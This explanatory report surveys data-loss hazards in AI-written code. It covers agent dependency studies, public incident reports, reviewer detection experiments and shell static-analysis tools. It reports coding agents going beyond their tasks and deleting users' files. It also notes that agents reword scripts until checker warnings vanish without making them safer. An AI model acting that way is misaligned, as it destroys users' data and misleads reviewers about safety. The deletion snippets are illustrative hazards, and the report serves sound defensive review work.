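A larger body of research examines whether AI models can correctly identify the software their code needs. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) asked three coding agents to write complete programs and list the packages each one required. They then tried each program in a new container, an isolated system with little beyond the language's basic tools. The study covered 50 tasks in four languages, for a total of 1,000 runs, including repeated trials for one agent.

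On the first attempt, Claude Code's programs ran in 96% of the JavaScript tasks but only 18% of the Java tasks. In C++, its programs ran in 36% of tasks, compared with 80% for Google's Gemini Code Assist, whose rate in Python was 32%. Vangala and Malik then passed each error message back to the agent and let it try again, up to ten times. Claude Code eventually succeeded at every task, and the lowest final success rate for any agent and language was 94%.

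The agents evidently guessed poorly about the machine their code would run on. But a missing package usually stops the program with an error and leaves the data unchanged. The agents also relied on the error messages to make their repairs. An environment-dependent hazard produces no error where the agent tests the code, so the same trial and repair would leave it in place. Vangala and Malik also chose tasks that needed no credentials or outside services, which rules out mistakes such as connecting to the wrong database.

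In *Environment-Aware Code Generation*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models exactly which library versions to write for. At the first attempt, DeepSeek-v3 solved 23.9% of the paper's new version-specific tasks, compared with 88.4% of the tasks in HumanEval+, a common test of short Python functions. The best model on the new tasks, GPT-4.1-mini, solved 27.76%. The new tasks also use many more libraries than HumanEval+, so the need to match versions probably explains only part of the gap. These models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

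Version errors can be destructive. In older Python versions, for example, `shutil.rmtree` deleted the contents of folders that Windows junctions pointed to. Neither study looked for such cases. Both scored whether the code ran and gave the right result, so a program that did its job could pass even if it also deleted unrelated data.

### Public reports of damage

Users' reports can show what happens to real files, which benchmarks can't. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. The analysis was groundwork for YoloFS, a filesystem that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. Of the reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from a US government database of software vulnerabilities.

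Zhong and colleagues classified only 158 of the reports as incidents with confirmed harm, and some of that harm was leaked passwords and keys rather than lost data. Another 49 reports demonstrated a way to attack an agent, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had harmed anyone.

A reported problem could have several causes. The harness, the program that carries out an agent's commands and limits what it may do, was a cause in 218 reports, the AI model in 168, and the user's handling of approval requests in 105. The model mostly erred in choosing what to do, pursuing the wrong goal in 76 reports and going beyond its task in 50. It misused a tool in only 27, including the case where broken quoting wiped a user's drive.

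Some of the trigger conditions from the previous section recur. In one report, Claude Code's shell lost track of its working directory after the user interrupted it, and a command meant to empty a build folder ran in the project's main folder. In another, the agent followed Windows junctions while removing old copies of a project and deleted folders from the user's profile.

Where the outcome was known, 40% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks caused harm that the user could not fully undo, with total loss in 23% and partial loss in 17%. The harm took substantial effort to repair in another 29% and was easy to repair in the remaining 31%. These shares probably make the typical accident look worse than it is, because people have little reason to write about harm they can repair in seconds.

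The study cannot establish how often losses occur because nobody knows how many sessions the agents ran or what fraction of losses their users reported. Any estimate is very sensitive to both. With a hypothetical 100 million sessions, the 158 incidents would imply about one loss in every 6,300 sessions if users reported one loss in 100, or one in every 63 if they reported one in 10,000. For the same reason, the 97 reports about Claude Code and 28 about GitHub Copilot do not show that Claude Code is more dangerous. It may have had more users, or users who were more inclined to file reports.

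For code that passes review and does harm later, the 290 reports offer almost nothing. Zhong and colleagues give a one-line description of each, and nearly all of the losses followed at once from something an agent or its harness did. There are two fairly clear cases of a written script that did harm when it ran:

- Claude changed a script that generated audio so that it automatically deleted 50 vocal samples, which the user had spent seven sessions selecting.
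- Cursor wrote a backup script that copied a folder into itself over and over until it reached Windows' limit on path length. The project folder was then deleted.

The first resembles an environment-dependent hazard, because the script would presumably have done no harm on a test machine with no selected samples. The second looks more like an ordinary bug that a trial run on a disposable folder would have exposed. Neither description mentions anyone reviewing or testing the script.

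This doesn't mean such losses are rare. Zhong and colleagues were looking for misuse of files by agents, and a script that wipes a disk three months after an agent wrote it would probably be reported publicly as a bug in the script. The user might not know that an AI model had written it. In the reports that show when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed it immediately and 10% later, as one would expect from a collection of immediate accidents.

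### Comparisons with code written by people

People wrote the Steam script, the Kyoto backup script and the GitHub test suite, so those examples don't show whether AI-written code is any worse. No published study compares how often AI-written and human-written code carry environment-dependent hazards. The available comparisons measure other faults, often in pull requests, which a project's maintainers can accept (merge) or reject.

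*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied code changes made between December 2024 and July 2025 by five AI agents and by people. It tracked merged pull requests for 90 days to see how many the projects later reverted (undid). It also searched the added code for security smells, patterns that often indicate a vulnerability, such as a password written into a program.

*Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) studied changes to the files that describe servers and databases for tools such as Terraform. It paired 2,645 Terraform pull requests by agents with human ones from the same projects and searched both for six kinds of questionable design choice.

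| Share of pull requests | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reverted within 90 days of merging (Kraishan) | Codex 6.1%, Claude Code 10.5%, Cursor 11.4%, Copilot 12.5%, Devin 14.5% | 11.5% |
| Contained a security smell (Kraishan) | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Introduced a questionable Terraform choice (Barrak and colleagues) | 10.4% | 10.3% |

Only Codex and Devin differed from people on reverts by more than chance would explain, and in opposite directions. None of this suggests that agents generally write much worse code than people.

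The Terraform comparison comes closest to the hazards discussed here. One of the most common questionable choices was having no remote state, where Terraform keeps its state file on a single computer instead of in shared storage. Grigorev's state file was stored this way, on an old computer, before the DataTalks.Club database was lost. But the near-identical rates cover all six kinds of choice together, and four of the other five, such as keeping logs too long, mainly waste money or energy.

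Barrak and colleagues also labelled changes that would destroy or replace a resource holding data. Only three examples appeared among the 240 pull requests they used to check their labels, so they treat the results for this label as tentative.

Similar rates might hide a real difference for several reasons. A project may revert a change because nobody wanted the feature. A hazard whose trigger condition first occurs after four months falls outside Kraishan's 90 days. Kraishan's search for smells covered only Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, so it left out shell scripts. People may also give agents simpler jobs.

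The human group probably contains some AI-written code, too. After removing automated accounts, Barrak and colleagues found traces of agents in 12.3% of the pull requests that appeared to come from people. They could reclassify those, but code copied from a chatbot may leave no trace. Any such code in the human group makes the two groups look more alike.

A comparison of individual functions is less favourable to AI. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026) compares almost 800,000 pairs of functions in Python, Java and C, each with a human and an AI version written to the same description. The AI versions were roughly half as long and had about half as many branches. In Python and Java, the AI versions had more serious security findings, while in C the human versions did. The study recommends that reviewers check AI code for missing validation and insecure defaults.

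Missing validation is relevant because the Steam script lacked a check for an empty value. But the comparison with human code may be a little unfair to the models. People often add such checks after something has gone wrong, as Valve did, so a published human function may include years of repairs that a model given only a short description has no access to.

Barrak and colleagues found that agents' pull requests were about four times as large as people's. Even if hazards were equally common per line in both, the average agent pull request would contain about four times as many. Agents could also add hazards by making it easy to write scripts that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

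A project's acceptance of AI-written code is weak evidence that somebody looked for these hazards. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) scanned 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and concluded that merging does not reliably indicate good code. The fixes introduced bugs less often than untidy code, but the bugs were often severe. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), citing work by Duma and colleagues, reports that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review. Somebody may have read the code without leaving a comment, but automated tests may have been the only check on many of these changes.

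## What human reviewers catch by reading

A reviewer has some chance of finding a hazard by reading an AI-written change, as users spotted the dangerous line in Steam. But those users already knew that Steam had deleted somebody's files, and a reviewer has no such clue before release.

### One blank line

Suppose a web service has to delete the accounts of users who ask to leave. Horowitz and Heer (2026), in *ShellVis*, present this script as the work of a code assistant:

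```
cat users-to-delete.txt | while read LINE; do
  rm -rf "users/$LINE"
done
```

The text file has one user name per line. `read` puts each line into `LINE` in turn, and `rm -rf` deletes the folder of that name inside `users`. If the file has a blank third line, the script does this:

| Line in the file | Command after substitution | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `alice` | `rm -rf "users/alice"` | Deletes Alice's folder |
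| `bob` | `rm -rf "users/bob"` | Deletes Bob's folder |
| (blank) | `rm -rf "users/"` | Deletes the whole `users` folder |
| `carol` | `rm -rf "users/carol"` | Nothing left to delete, and `-f` suppresses the error |

The script then exits with a success code. A test that checked only whether Alice, Bob and Carol were gone would pass, even with this file. To expose the fault, a test would need a blank line in its list and a check that somebody else's folder was still there.

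The trigger condition is a blank line in a data file, which the reviewer may never see. A list that somebody exports from a spreadsheet or edits by hand can easily contain one.

The script looks careful. The quotation marks handle names with spaces, and the `users/` prefix limits the damage to one folder, but that folder holds everybody's files. A reviewer who mentally tries the line with a typical name gets `users/alice`, which is correct. Other familiar idioms can mislead in the same way. For example, Python's `with conn:` block looks like a database transaction even when a library setting stops it from working as one.

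Even a repair can look right and leave the hazard in place. If someone filtered out empty lines before the loop, a line containing only spaces would still get through, and `read` would strip the spaces and leave `LINE` empty. Bash's `-u` option would not catch this, because `LINE` is set, though empty. Writing `"users/${LINE:?}"` stops the loop with an error whenever `LINE` is empty.

Horowitz and Heer used this script in a study of ShellVis, a tool that runs a shell script each time the programmer saves it and shows what each command did. The script runs in a sandbox, a simulated copy of the file system, so mistakes do not affect the real files. Seven people with between 1 and 20 years of shell experience tried the tool on four tasks. For the deletion script, they had to decide whether the assistant's code was correct.

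Participants discovered the blank line and what it did, but all seven had the display, so the study gives no detection rate for reading the script without it. They all rated the sandbox as helpful, which suggests they liked it but doesn't show that it made them more accurate.

The display shows one pass through a loop at a time, and several participants remarked that odd behaviour could go unnoticed in the passes that were not on screen. In a list of 500 names, the blank line would appear at only one of 500 slider positions. If that day's list had no blank line, the display would show nothing wrong. Three participants described putting `echo` in front of a dangerous command so that the script prints it instead of running it, which has the same limitations.

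### How many planted faults reviewers find

To measure how often reviewers catch faults by reading alone, researchers plant a fault in some code, ask people to review it and count how many notice. The experiments below used security faults, not accidental deletions, but one closely resembles the blank line.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review about 140 lines of Java for managing employees' holidays. Each person received one of two versions. One contained an SQL injection, a well-known fault that lets an outsider insert database commands into an input. The other let employees buy extra days of holiday without checking that the number was positive, so an employee who entered minus five would receive money instead of paying it.

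Both faults came from a missing input check, and reviewers could see everything they needed to find them. 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection, but only 14 of 66 (21%) found the unchecked number. For comparison, about half of all participants found an ordinary bug that Braz and colleagues had also planted.

The unchecked number is more like an environment-dependent hazard. The faulty line multiplies days by a price and, like `rm -rf "users/$LINE"`, goes wrong only for values a reviewer wouldn't normally think of.

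Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Of the 28 who had missed the SQL injection, 13 now found it, but only 7 of the 52 who had missed the unchecked number did. In total, 45 of the original 66 never found the unchecked number.

A warning had a much larger effect in a later experiment. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of Java for registering users. The code wrote users' passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break. Some reviewers received no special instructions. Others were told to look for security problems, and some of these also got a checklist of either 22 general questions or seven chosen to suit this code.

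| Instructions | Found the logged password | Found the outdated method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |
| The same, with the general checklist | 16 of 35 (46%) | 20 of 35 (57%) |
| The same, with the short checklist | 19 of 41 (46%) | 28 of 41 (68%) |

A one-sentence instruction made a large difference, but neither checklist added a statistically significant improvement, even though both contained questions about the planted faults. One reviewer missed the outdated method after assuming that it "could be configured in another part of the software". A reviewer makes the same mistake by assuming that other code has already removed the blank lines.

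The two experiments suggest that an instruction helps most when reviewers already know what the fault looks like. Many developers have heard that MD5 is unsafe and only need reminding to look for it. An unchecked number has no recognisable sign like that, so a general warning gives reviewers little to search for. The instruction "Look for anything that could destroy data" may therefore work well for catching a bare `rm -rf "$DIR"/*` but less well for catching the loop over user names.

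These percentages do not transfer directly to environment-dependent hazards. The reviewers of the Java code had every relevant line in front of them, whereas the trigger for an environment-dependent hazard is usually somewhere else, so the hazard should be harder to find. But `rm -rf` is a well-known danger sign and may attract more attention than a multiplication. Braz and colleagues also acknowledge that people may read more attentively when the project is their own.

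Adding reviewers should help. If two people each had a 21% chance of finding a fault, and their chances were independent, at least one would find it 38% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because colleagues who work on the same servers tend to picture the same environment and so miss the same things. In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones.

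### How closely people read AI-written changes

Participants in an experiment have agreed to read the code, but in public projects there is often no record that anyone has. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) reports that 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents had no recorded review by a person or an AI tool, the figure cited in the previous section. Including those reviewed only by AI tools, 84% had no recorded human review.

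In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a human reviewer took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% on people's changes.

Review practice has also been changing quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covered only merged pull requests, from a different set of public projects. The share of agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same rate as for human-written ones.

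In 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had asked the agent to write it. The corresponding figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes receive more independent review than people's if this developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as an author checking their own work. For environment-dependent hazards, it seems safer to count the developer as an author, because someone who has watched an agent's tests pass on their own machine is likely to have that machine in mind when reading the code.

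Inside one company, reading became thinner as AI use grew. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer had set a goal of doubling output with AI. Between early 2024 and April 2026:

- the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%
- the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%
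- the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The problem at the company was the quantity of code, as the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. After allowing for author, month and size, He and colleagues found that AI-written changes were about as likely as others to get a human review, and received about 9% more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* likewise cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review.

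The company did not revert a larger share of its changes as review declined, which He and colleagues take as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. This is only slightly reassuring for environment-dependent hazards, because nobody would have a reason to revert the user-deletion script until it received a list with a blank line.

Individual reviewers may also relax as they get used to agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests during 2025. From the first tenth of their reviews to the last, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The agents were improving over the same months, so some of this change may reflect justified trust. Comments are also a rough measure of effort, because most were short to begin with. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) gives a median of 11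 words.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 developers, and 61.1% said they required more evidence before approving an AI-written change than a human-written one. Yet 55.2% said that reasoning through the critical cases themselves was sufficient for AI-written changes, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. This reasoning is sufficient only if the reviewer includes the blank line among the critical cases.

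People may also act differently from how they say they do. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a revision labelled as human or AI work. The label had no clear effect on their decisions, but more complex code made them more likely to accept a wrong revision. That would be a concern if agents' changes were harder to follow than people's, but Agarwal and colleagues note that studies disagree even about whose changes are larger.

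### A reading procedure

The evidence suggests giving reviewers a definite thing to search for. The following procedure does this, with one reading of the change devoted only to data loss:

1. List every operation that can delete, overwrite or replace data.
2. Trace each operand (each path, address, name or condition that the operation acts on) back to where its value comes from.
3. Ask what happens if that source is empty, if it is relative, and if it points to production.

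The list should include operations that do not look like deletions. Horowitz and Heer's demonstration of ShellVis has a good example, in a script that sorts photos by year:

```
mv $f $year
```

If a folder called `2022` exists, this line moves a photo from that year into it. Otherwise, the line renames the photo to `2022`, and the next photo from that year overwrites it. The line does no harm on a machine that still has the folders from an earlier run. Database resets, `terraform apply` and commands that copy one folder over another also belong on the list.

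Tracing usually takes the reviewer outside the changed lines. The value might come from an argument, a settings file, another program's output or a list that a different team maintains. In the Steam script, it would have meant going back hundreds of lines. For the deletion loop, the trace ends at `users-to-delete.txt`, and the three questions give these answers:

| Question | What happens in the deletion loop | What the reviewer could ask for |
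|---|---|---|
| What if it is empty? | A blank line deletes every user's folder | A check on `LINE` immediately before the deletion |
| What if it is relative? | In the wrong folder there is usually no list, so nothing happens; in another copy of the service, the script deletes that copy's users | A full path that the script verifies before it starts |
| What if it points to production? | A test list containing `alice` deletes the real Alice | A check that the list belongs to this server |

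"That never happens" is a common answer to such questions, and it is sometimes correct. The reviewer can then ask which line of code prevents it. If no line does, the protection depends on everyone's habits staying the same.

The three questions do not cover every trigger condition. Reviewers still need the separate questions listed earlier for links that lead out of a folder, scripts replaced during a run and Terraform state files.

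The procedure as a whole is untested, and the evidence for its parts varies:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Telling reviewers what kind of fault to look for | Tested with security faults, where it helped a great deal with recognisable ones and much less with an unchecked number; not tested with data loss |
| Listing destructive operations | Reasonable but untested |
| Tracing operands to their sources | Untested; some reviewers who found the unchecked number said that they routinely check a function's inputs |
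| Asking the three questions | Untested; security checklists added no clear benefit to a plain instruction |
| Keeping changes simple | Singh and colleagues' experiment supports it for incorrect revisions in general |

The checklist result is a reason not to turn the three questions into boxes to tick. A few participants in Braz and colleagues' checklist experiment said they had ignored the checklist or read it only after finishing the review. Asking the reviewer to write down each destructive operation and the source of its operands might work better, because a colleague can see at once if an entry is missing, but nobody has shown that it does. A written trace also shows when the answer depends on a file or server that the reviewer cannot see. The reviewer will then find out faster by running the script on a disposable folder, with a blank line in the list, than by reading further.

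## What static analysis finds without running the code

A program can trace a deletion back through hundreds of lines much faster than a reviewer can. The simplest static analysis tools compare code with patterns that have caused problems before. More advanced tools work out which values each variable could hold and what each command would do with those values. Both kinds usually take seconds, so a team can run them on every change before anyone reviews it.

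### Pattern checks in ShellCheck

More than 60% of popular shell projects on GitHub use ShellCheck, according to Lazarek and colleagues. Its rule for the Steam line has the number SC2115, and the documentation page ShellCheck's *SC2115* uses that line as its example:

```
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*          # warning
rm -rf "${STEAMROOT:?}/"*      # suggested repair
```

As in the repaired loop over user names, `:?` stops the script with an error if the value is missing. The page recommends the same protection for a value that comes from another command, however simple the command looks. A machine that has reached its limit on the number of running programs may be unable to start the command, which leaves the value blank.

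SC2115 responds to the form of the deletion line, not to where the value came from. It therefore also gives a warning here:

```
STEAMROOT="$HOME/.steam"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
```

`STEAMROOT` cannot be empty in this script, because it holds `/.steam` even if `HOME` is empty. A ShellCheck user has complained about such false alarms, and the complaint is still open. One false alarm is easy to handle, because adding `:?` takes a moment and protects the line if somebody later changes the assignment. But when there are many, developers get used to adding the comment that disables the rule, and ShellCheck then won't warn about that line even if a later change makes it dangerous.

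Another rule, SC2154, warns about variables that a script uses but never assigns. It sounds ideal for catching unset variables, but it skips names written entirely in capitals:

```
rm -rf "$cache_dir/data"       # warning: nothing assigns cache_dir
rm -rf "$CACHE_DIR/data"       # no warning from SC2154
```

ShellCheck doesn't warn about unassigned variables whose names are in capitals, because shell programmers usually write environment variables that way and use lower case for a script's own variables. Environment variables come from outside the script, so a correct script may never assign them, and warning about each one would produce many false alarms. However, the exemption covers the values that differ from one machine to the next.

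ShellCheck warns about an unassigned variable in capitals if its name looks like a misspelling. ShellCheck's *SC2153* gives the example of a script that assigns `MY_VARIABLE` and then uses `MYVARIABLE`. To get warnings about other unassigned variables in capitals, a team has to switch on `check-unassigned-uppercase`, one of the extra checks in ShellCheck's *Optional* list. A change in the code repository of Freifunk Stuttgart, a German community network, switches it on for four scripts because almost all of their variables are in capitals.

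The way somebody silences an SC2154 warning matters too. For a variable that the developer is sure has a value, ShellCheck's page offers several options, including these:

```
rm -rf "${cache_dir:?}/data"   # stops if the value is missing

: "${cache_dir:=}"             # replaces a missing value with empty text
rm -rf "$cache_dir/data"
```

If the developer is wrong, the script with `:?` stops, and the one with the empty default deletes `/data`. The default also keeps Bash's `-u` option from catching the error, because the variable now counts as set. A coding agent told to clear every warning could choose either.

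ShellCheck also warns when a script does nothing about a possible `cd` failure, as in the earlier build-folder example. Code Climate, which reproduces ShellCheck's documentation for this rule, gives two important exceptions. There is no warning if `cd` stands to the left of `&&`, as it does in the Steam assignment and in `cd $BUILD_DIR && rm -rf ./*`. Nor is there one if the script contains `set -e`, an option that makes Bash stop when a command fails. One `set -e` anywhere in the file removes the warning, even though the option does not always work. ShellCheck's list of optional checks includes a case where it doesn't, shown here on separate lines:

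```
set -e
func() { cp *.txt ~/backup; rm *.txt; }
func && echo ok
```

Bash ignores `set -e` inside a function when `&&` tests the function's result. Suppose the function copies files with `cp` and then deletes the originals with `rm`. If the disk is full, `cp` fails, but Bash continues and `rm` deletes the only complete copies. On a test machine with free space, the script works. ShellCheck can detect that `set -e` is being ignored, but only if the team has enabled `check-set-e-suppressed`.

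ShellCheck is mostly a pattern checker, but it also has a dataflow analysis, which follows values through the script. According to the manual published by Arch Linux, this analysis is on by default. SC2115 evidently doesn't use it to rule out variables that cannot be empty.

### Following values through a script

SaSh, the tool that Lazarek and colleagues present in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, tries to work out what a script means. It uses symbolic execution, which simulates a program with placeholders for the values that are unknown before it runs. For the Steam script, the simulation goes like this:

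1. Nobody can tell in advance how a user will start the script, so SaSh lets `$0` stand for any text.
2. The script does different things depending on whether `cd` succeeds, so SaSh splits the simulation into two branches.
3. In the branch where `cd` succeeds, `STEAMROOT` holds the folder that the script entered. In the branch where it fails, `STEAMROOT` is empty.
4. On reaching `rm`, SaSh looks up a description of that command, which states that the paths it receives will no longer exist.
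5. A solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, checks each branch for the loss of a critical location such as `/` or `/home`.

The last step can be written as a formula. *P* stands for everything that must be true for the script to follow a particular branch, and *S* for the condition that no critical location disappears. SaSh reports a bug if

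*P* ∧ *S* has no solution,

where ∧ means "and". In the branch where `cd` fails, *P* includes `STEAMROOT = ""`, so `rm` receives `/*` and *S* cannot be true. In the other branch, `STEAMROOT` could conceivably be `/home`, but it could also be an ordinary folder, so a solution exists and SaSh reports nothing. SaSh therefore looks for branches where harm is unavoidable, not merely possible.

Trying every route through a script would take too long, since the 83 branching points in the Steam script could in principle produce 2⁸³ routes, or about 10²⁵. SaSh reduces the work by tracking only how an unknown piece of text begins, how it ends and how many words the shell may split it into. It also makes a quick first pass that follows only the side of each branch with more potentially destructive commands. In debootstrap, a script that installs Debian Linux, an empty argument could cause the user's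 home folder to be deleted. SaSh found that bug within 30 seconds using the quick pass, but not within an hour without it.

SaSh also simplifies by assuming that a command succeeds unless the script explicitly tests the result. If `cd /srv/app/build` is on a line of its own, SaSh doesn't consider what the next line would do if the `cd` failed. ShellCheck's `cd` rule covers that case when the script has no `set -e`, which is a reason to run both tools.

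### One script in three versions

Lazarek and colleagues compared the tools on the original Steam script, a repaired version, and a version that moves one slash but is just as dangerous. The essential lines are:

```
# Original
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*

# Repaired: the same assignment, then
if [ "$STEAMROOT" != "" ]; then
  rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*
fi

# Reworded
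STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)/"
rm -rf "$STEAMROOT"*
```

| Version | Can it delete everything the user owns? | ShellCheck 0.11.0 | SaSh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Warns | Warns |
| Repaired | No | Gives the same warning | Silent about the deletion |
| Reworded | Yes | Silent about the deletion | Warns |

SaSh took 4.8 seconds to find the bug in the full 450-line script. Its message gives the line number and the cause, an empty `STEAMROOT`.

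The reworded version matters for AI-written code because agents often revise a script until its warnings disappear, and moving the slash removes the warning without making the script any safer. A team that requires a clean ShellCheck report should therefore check how an agent removed each warning about a deletion, and the `:?` repair is easy to recognise.

In an earlier proposal from 2025, Lazarek and colleagues give an even closer pair:

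```
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")" != "/" ]; then    # safe repair
if [ "$(realpath "$STEAMROOT/")"  = "/" ]; then    # unsafe repair
```

`realpath` returns a folder's full path, and the deletion is on the next line. The safe repair deletes files unless the folder is the root directory, while the unsafe one deletes them only if it is. Apart from spacing, the two repairs differ by a single exclamation mark, and ShellCheck's rule does not distinguish them.

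The same approach works for judging any other checker, using a script known to be dangerous, a repaired version, and a reworded version that is still dangerous. A checker that responds the same way to the first two is reacting to how the code looks, and a person will need to sort its warnings.

### How many bugs the tools find

Lazarek and colleagues tested SaSh on 61 real shell programs with 116 documented bugs, collected from sources such as Stack Overflow, GitHub and Debian's bug tracker. They also tested the repaired programs, and reworded versions of the programs that ShellCheck had flagged.

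| Test | SaSh | ShellCheck |
|---|---|---|
| Documented bugs found | 115 of 116 | 42 of 116 |
| Bugs found after rewording | 42 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Warnings that remained after the repair | 0 | 7 |

ShellCheck's count of 42 may be generous, because any related warning counted as a success even if it did not describe the bug. Eighteen of the 42 came from one MongoDB backup script whose author had marked comments with `//` instead of `#`. Without that script, ShellCheck found 24 of 98. It scored zero on the reworded programs, but Lazarek and colleagues wrote those versions to show how easily a pattern check fails, so the result doesn't measure how often ordinary programmers write code in such forms.

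SaSh's own score probably overstates its ability too. The tool looks for eight classes of bug, such as deleting a critical location or overwriting a file that nothing has read, and Lazarek and colleagues drew up those classes by reviewing the same programs they used to score it. Unfamiliar hazards would be harder for it to find.

The absence of false alarms means only that SaSh stopped warning about a bug once someone had fixed it. SaSh printed other warnings about the Steam script, and Lazarek and colleagues do not report how many of those were correct. They also ran SaSh on 119 scripts that they considered correct, which would have been a good test of false alarms, but they report only how long the analysis took.

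That missing number strongly affects what share of a tool's warnings are real. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 scripts carry a hazard and a tool finds all 40. If it also flags 1% of the 960 harmless scripts, it raises about ten false alarms, and four out of five warnings are real. If it flags 10% of them, it raises 96 false alarms, and most warnings are wrong.

*ABASH* (Mazurak and Zdancewic, 2007) counted false alarms on ordinary scripts. Its tool tracked whether each value in a script would turn into no words, one word or several, and was run on 49 scripts from popular internet repositories and 60 start-up scripts from Ubuntu, a version of Linux. It found real bugs in 20 of the internet scripts and none of the Ubuntu scripts, and raised false alarms on 11 scripts in each group. In seven of those 11 internet scripts, ruling out a false alarm required an understanding of the file system or of another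 program's output. SaSh's file system model and command descriptions supply some of that information, so its false-alarm rate may be lower, but nobody has published a comparable figure.

Mazurak and Zdancewic were mainly interested in security. They classed a bug as minor if, for example, setting the environment variables to sensible values before the run would avoid it. Ten of the 20 faulty scripts had a minor bug. Many of these bugs would be top priorities for someone looking for environment-dependent hazards.

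The best evidence that SaSh works on unfamiliar code comes from its use on current open-source projects. Lazarek and colleagues found 70 new bugs in 44 projects, checked each by hand and reported them all with repairs, 27 of which the maintainers had accepted by the time of writing. Going by the paper's short descriptions, 22 of the 70 could make a script delete the wrong files. Nearly all of those involve missing quotation marks, as in this simplified example:

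```
rm -rf $PROJECT/build
```

If `PROJECT` is `/home/ana/site`, the command deletes the build folder. If it is `/home/ana/my site`, the shell splits the path at the space, and `rm` deletes `/home/ana/my` and `site/build`. Folder names with spaces are common on personal computers and rare on the machines that run automated tests. ShellCheck has a rule about missing quotation marks, so it might also have caught many of these bugs. Lazarek and colleagues did not compare SaSh with ShellCheck or with a language model reading the same code.

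SaSh finished analysing 77 of the 119 correct scripts within a second and 110 within a minute, but three were still running after an hour. A team can set a time limit and use whatever warnings SaSh has found by then.

Six of the 61 buggy programs were commands of one to four lines that Claude agents had run. SaSh found all eight bugs in them, taking at most 0.12 seconds per command. The agents ran these commands directly, so the result doesn't show what review misses. It suggests that an agent's harness could check a command before running it without a noticeable delay.

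SaSh missed one bug, also in debootstrap. If a user asked only for a list of the packages an installation would need but also named a target folder, the script printed the list and then deleted the folder. Scripts are often meant to delete a folder the user names, so SaSh does not treat this as an error. A team could have SaSh protect such folders, but Lazarek and colleagues expect this would cause a large number of false alarms.

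### Why every command needs a description

A shell script mostly runs other programs, and its text does not show what those programs do. Even the effect of `rm` depends on its options and on whether its target is a file, a folder or missing. SaSh therefore needs a specification of each command that states what must be true before it runs and what will be true after it succeeds or fails.

People wrote SaSh's specifications by hand, and the collection is small. If a command has no specification, SaSh assumes that it has no effect. Suppose a company has its own program for emptying folders:

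```
wipe-folder "$OUTPUT/"
```

SaSh would not treat this line as a deletion, and ShellCheck's SC2115 would not fire either, because the line does not use `rm`.

*Caruca* (Lamprou, Lazarek and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to produce specifications automatically. The system uses a language model, GPT-4o, only to read a command's manual and list its options. It then generates many combinations of options and files, runs the command on each in an isolated copy of the file system, and records what changed. For `rm` alone, it generated 8,749,056 combinations.

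GPT-4o made no mistakes on the manuals for 116 of 120 common commands. Caruca's specifications were correct for 59 of the 60 commands that already had hand-written ones for comparison. The exception was `git`, the version-control program, which depends on a folder of project history that Caruca cannot set up. With at most two options per command, Caruca finished 103 of the 120 commands within an hour.

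Caruca misses some environment-dependent hazards, though. Lamprou and colleagues did not vary environment variables, so Caruca cannot discover that a command behaves differently when one of them changes. For example, PostgreSQL's `psql` program connects to the server named in the variable `PGHOST` if a script gives it no address. Caruca also records changes to files, so a command that deletes tables on a distant server could look harmless. Its model of the file system has no links, so it cannot find a case like the junctions in the September 2026 loss.

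Researchers have disagreed about whether shell scripts are worth analysing before they run. Some argued that scripts should be checked during execution because their behaviour depends so much on conditions at that time. Lazarek and colleagues (2025) defended analysis in advance because it warns a script's developer instead of its users. For cases where the analysis was inconclusive, they proposed a runtime monitor that would halt the script before a dangerous action.

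### Databases, infrastructure and settings

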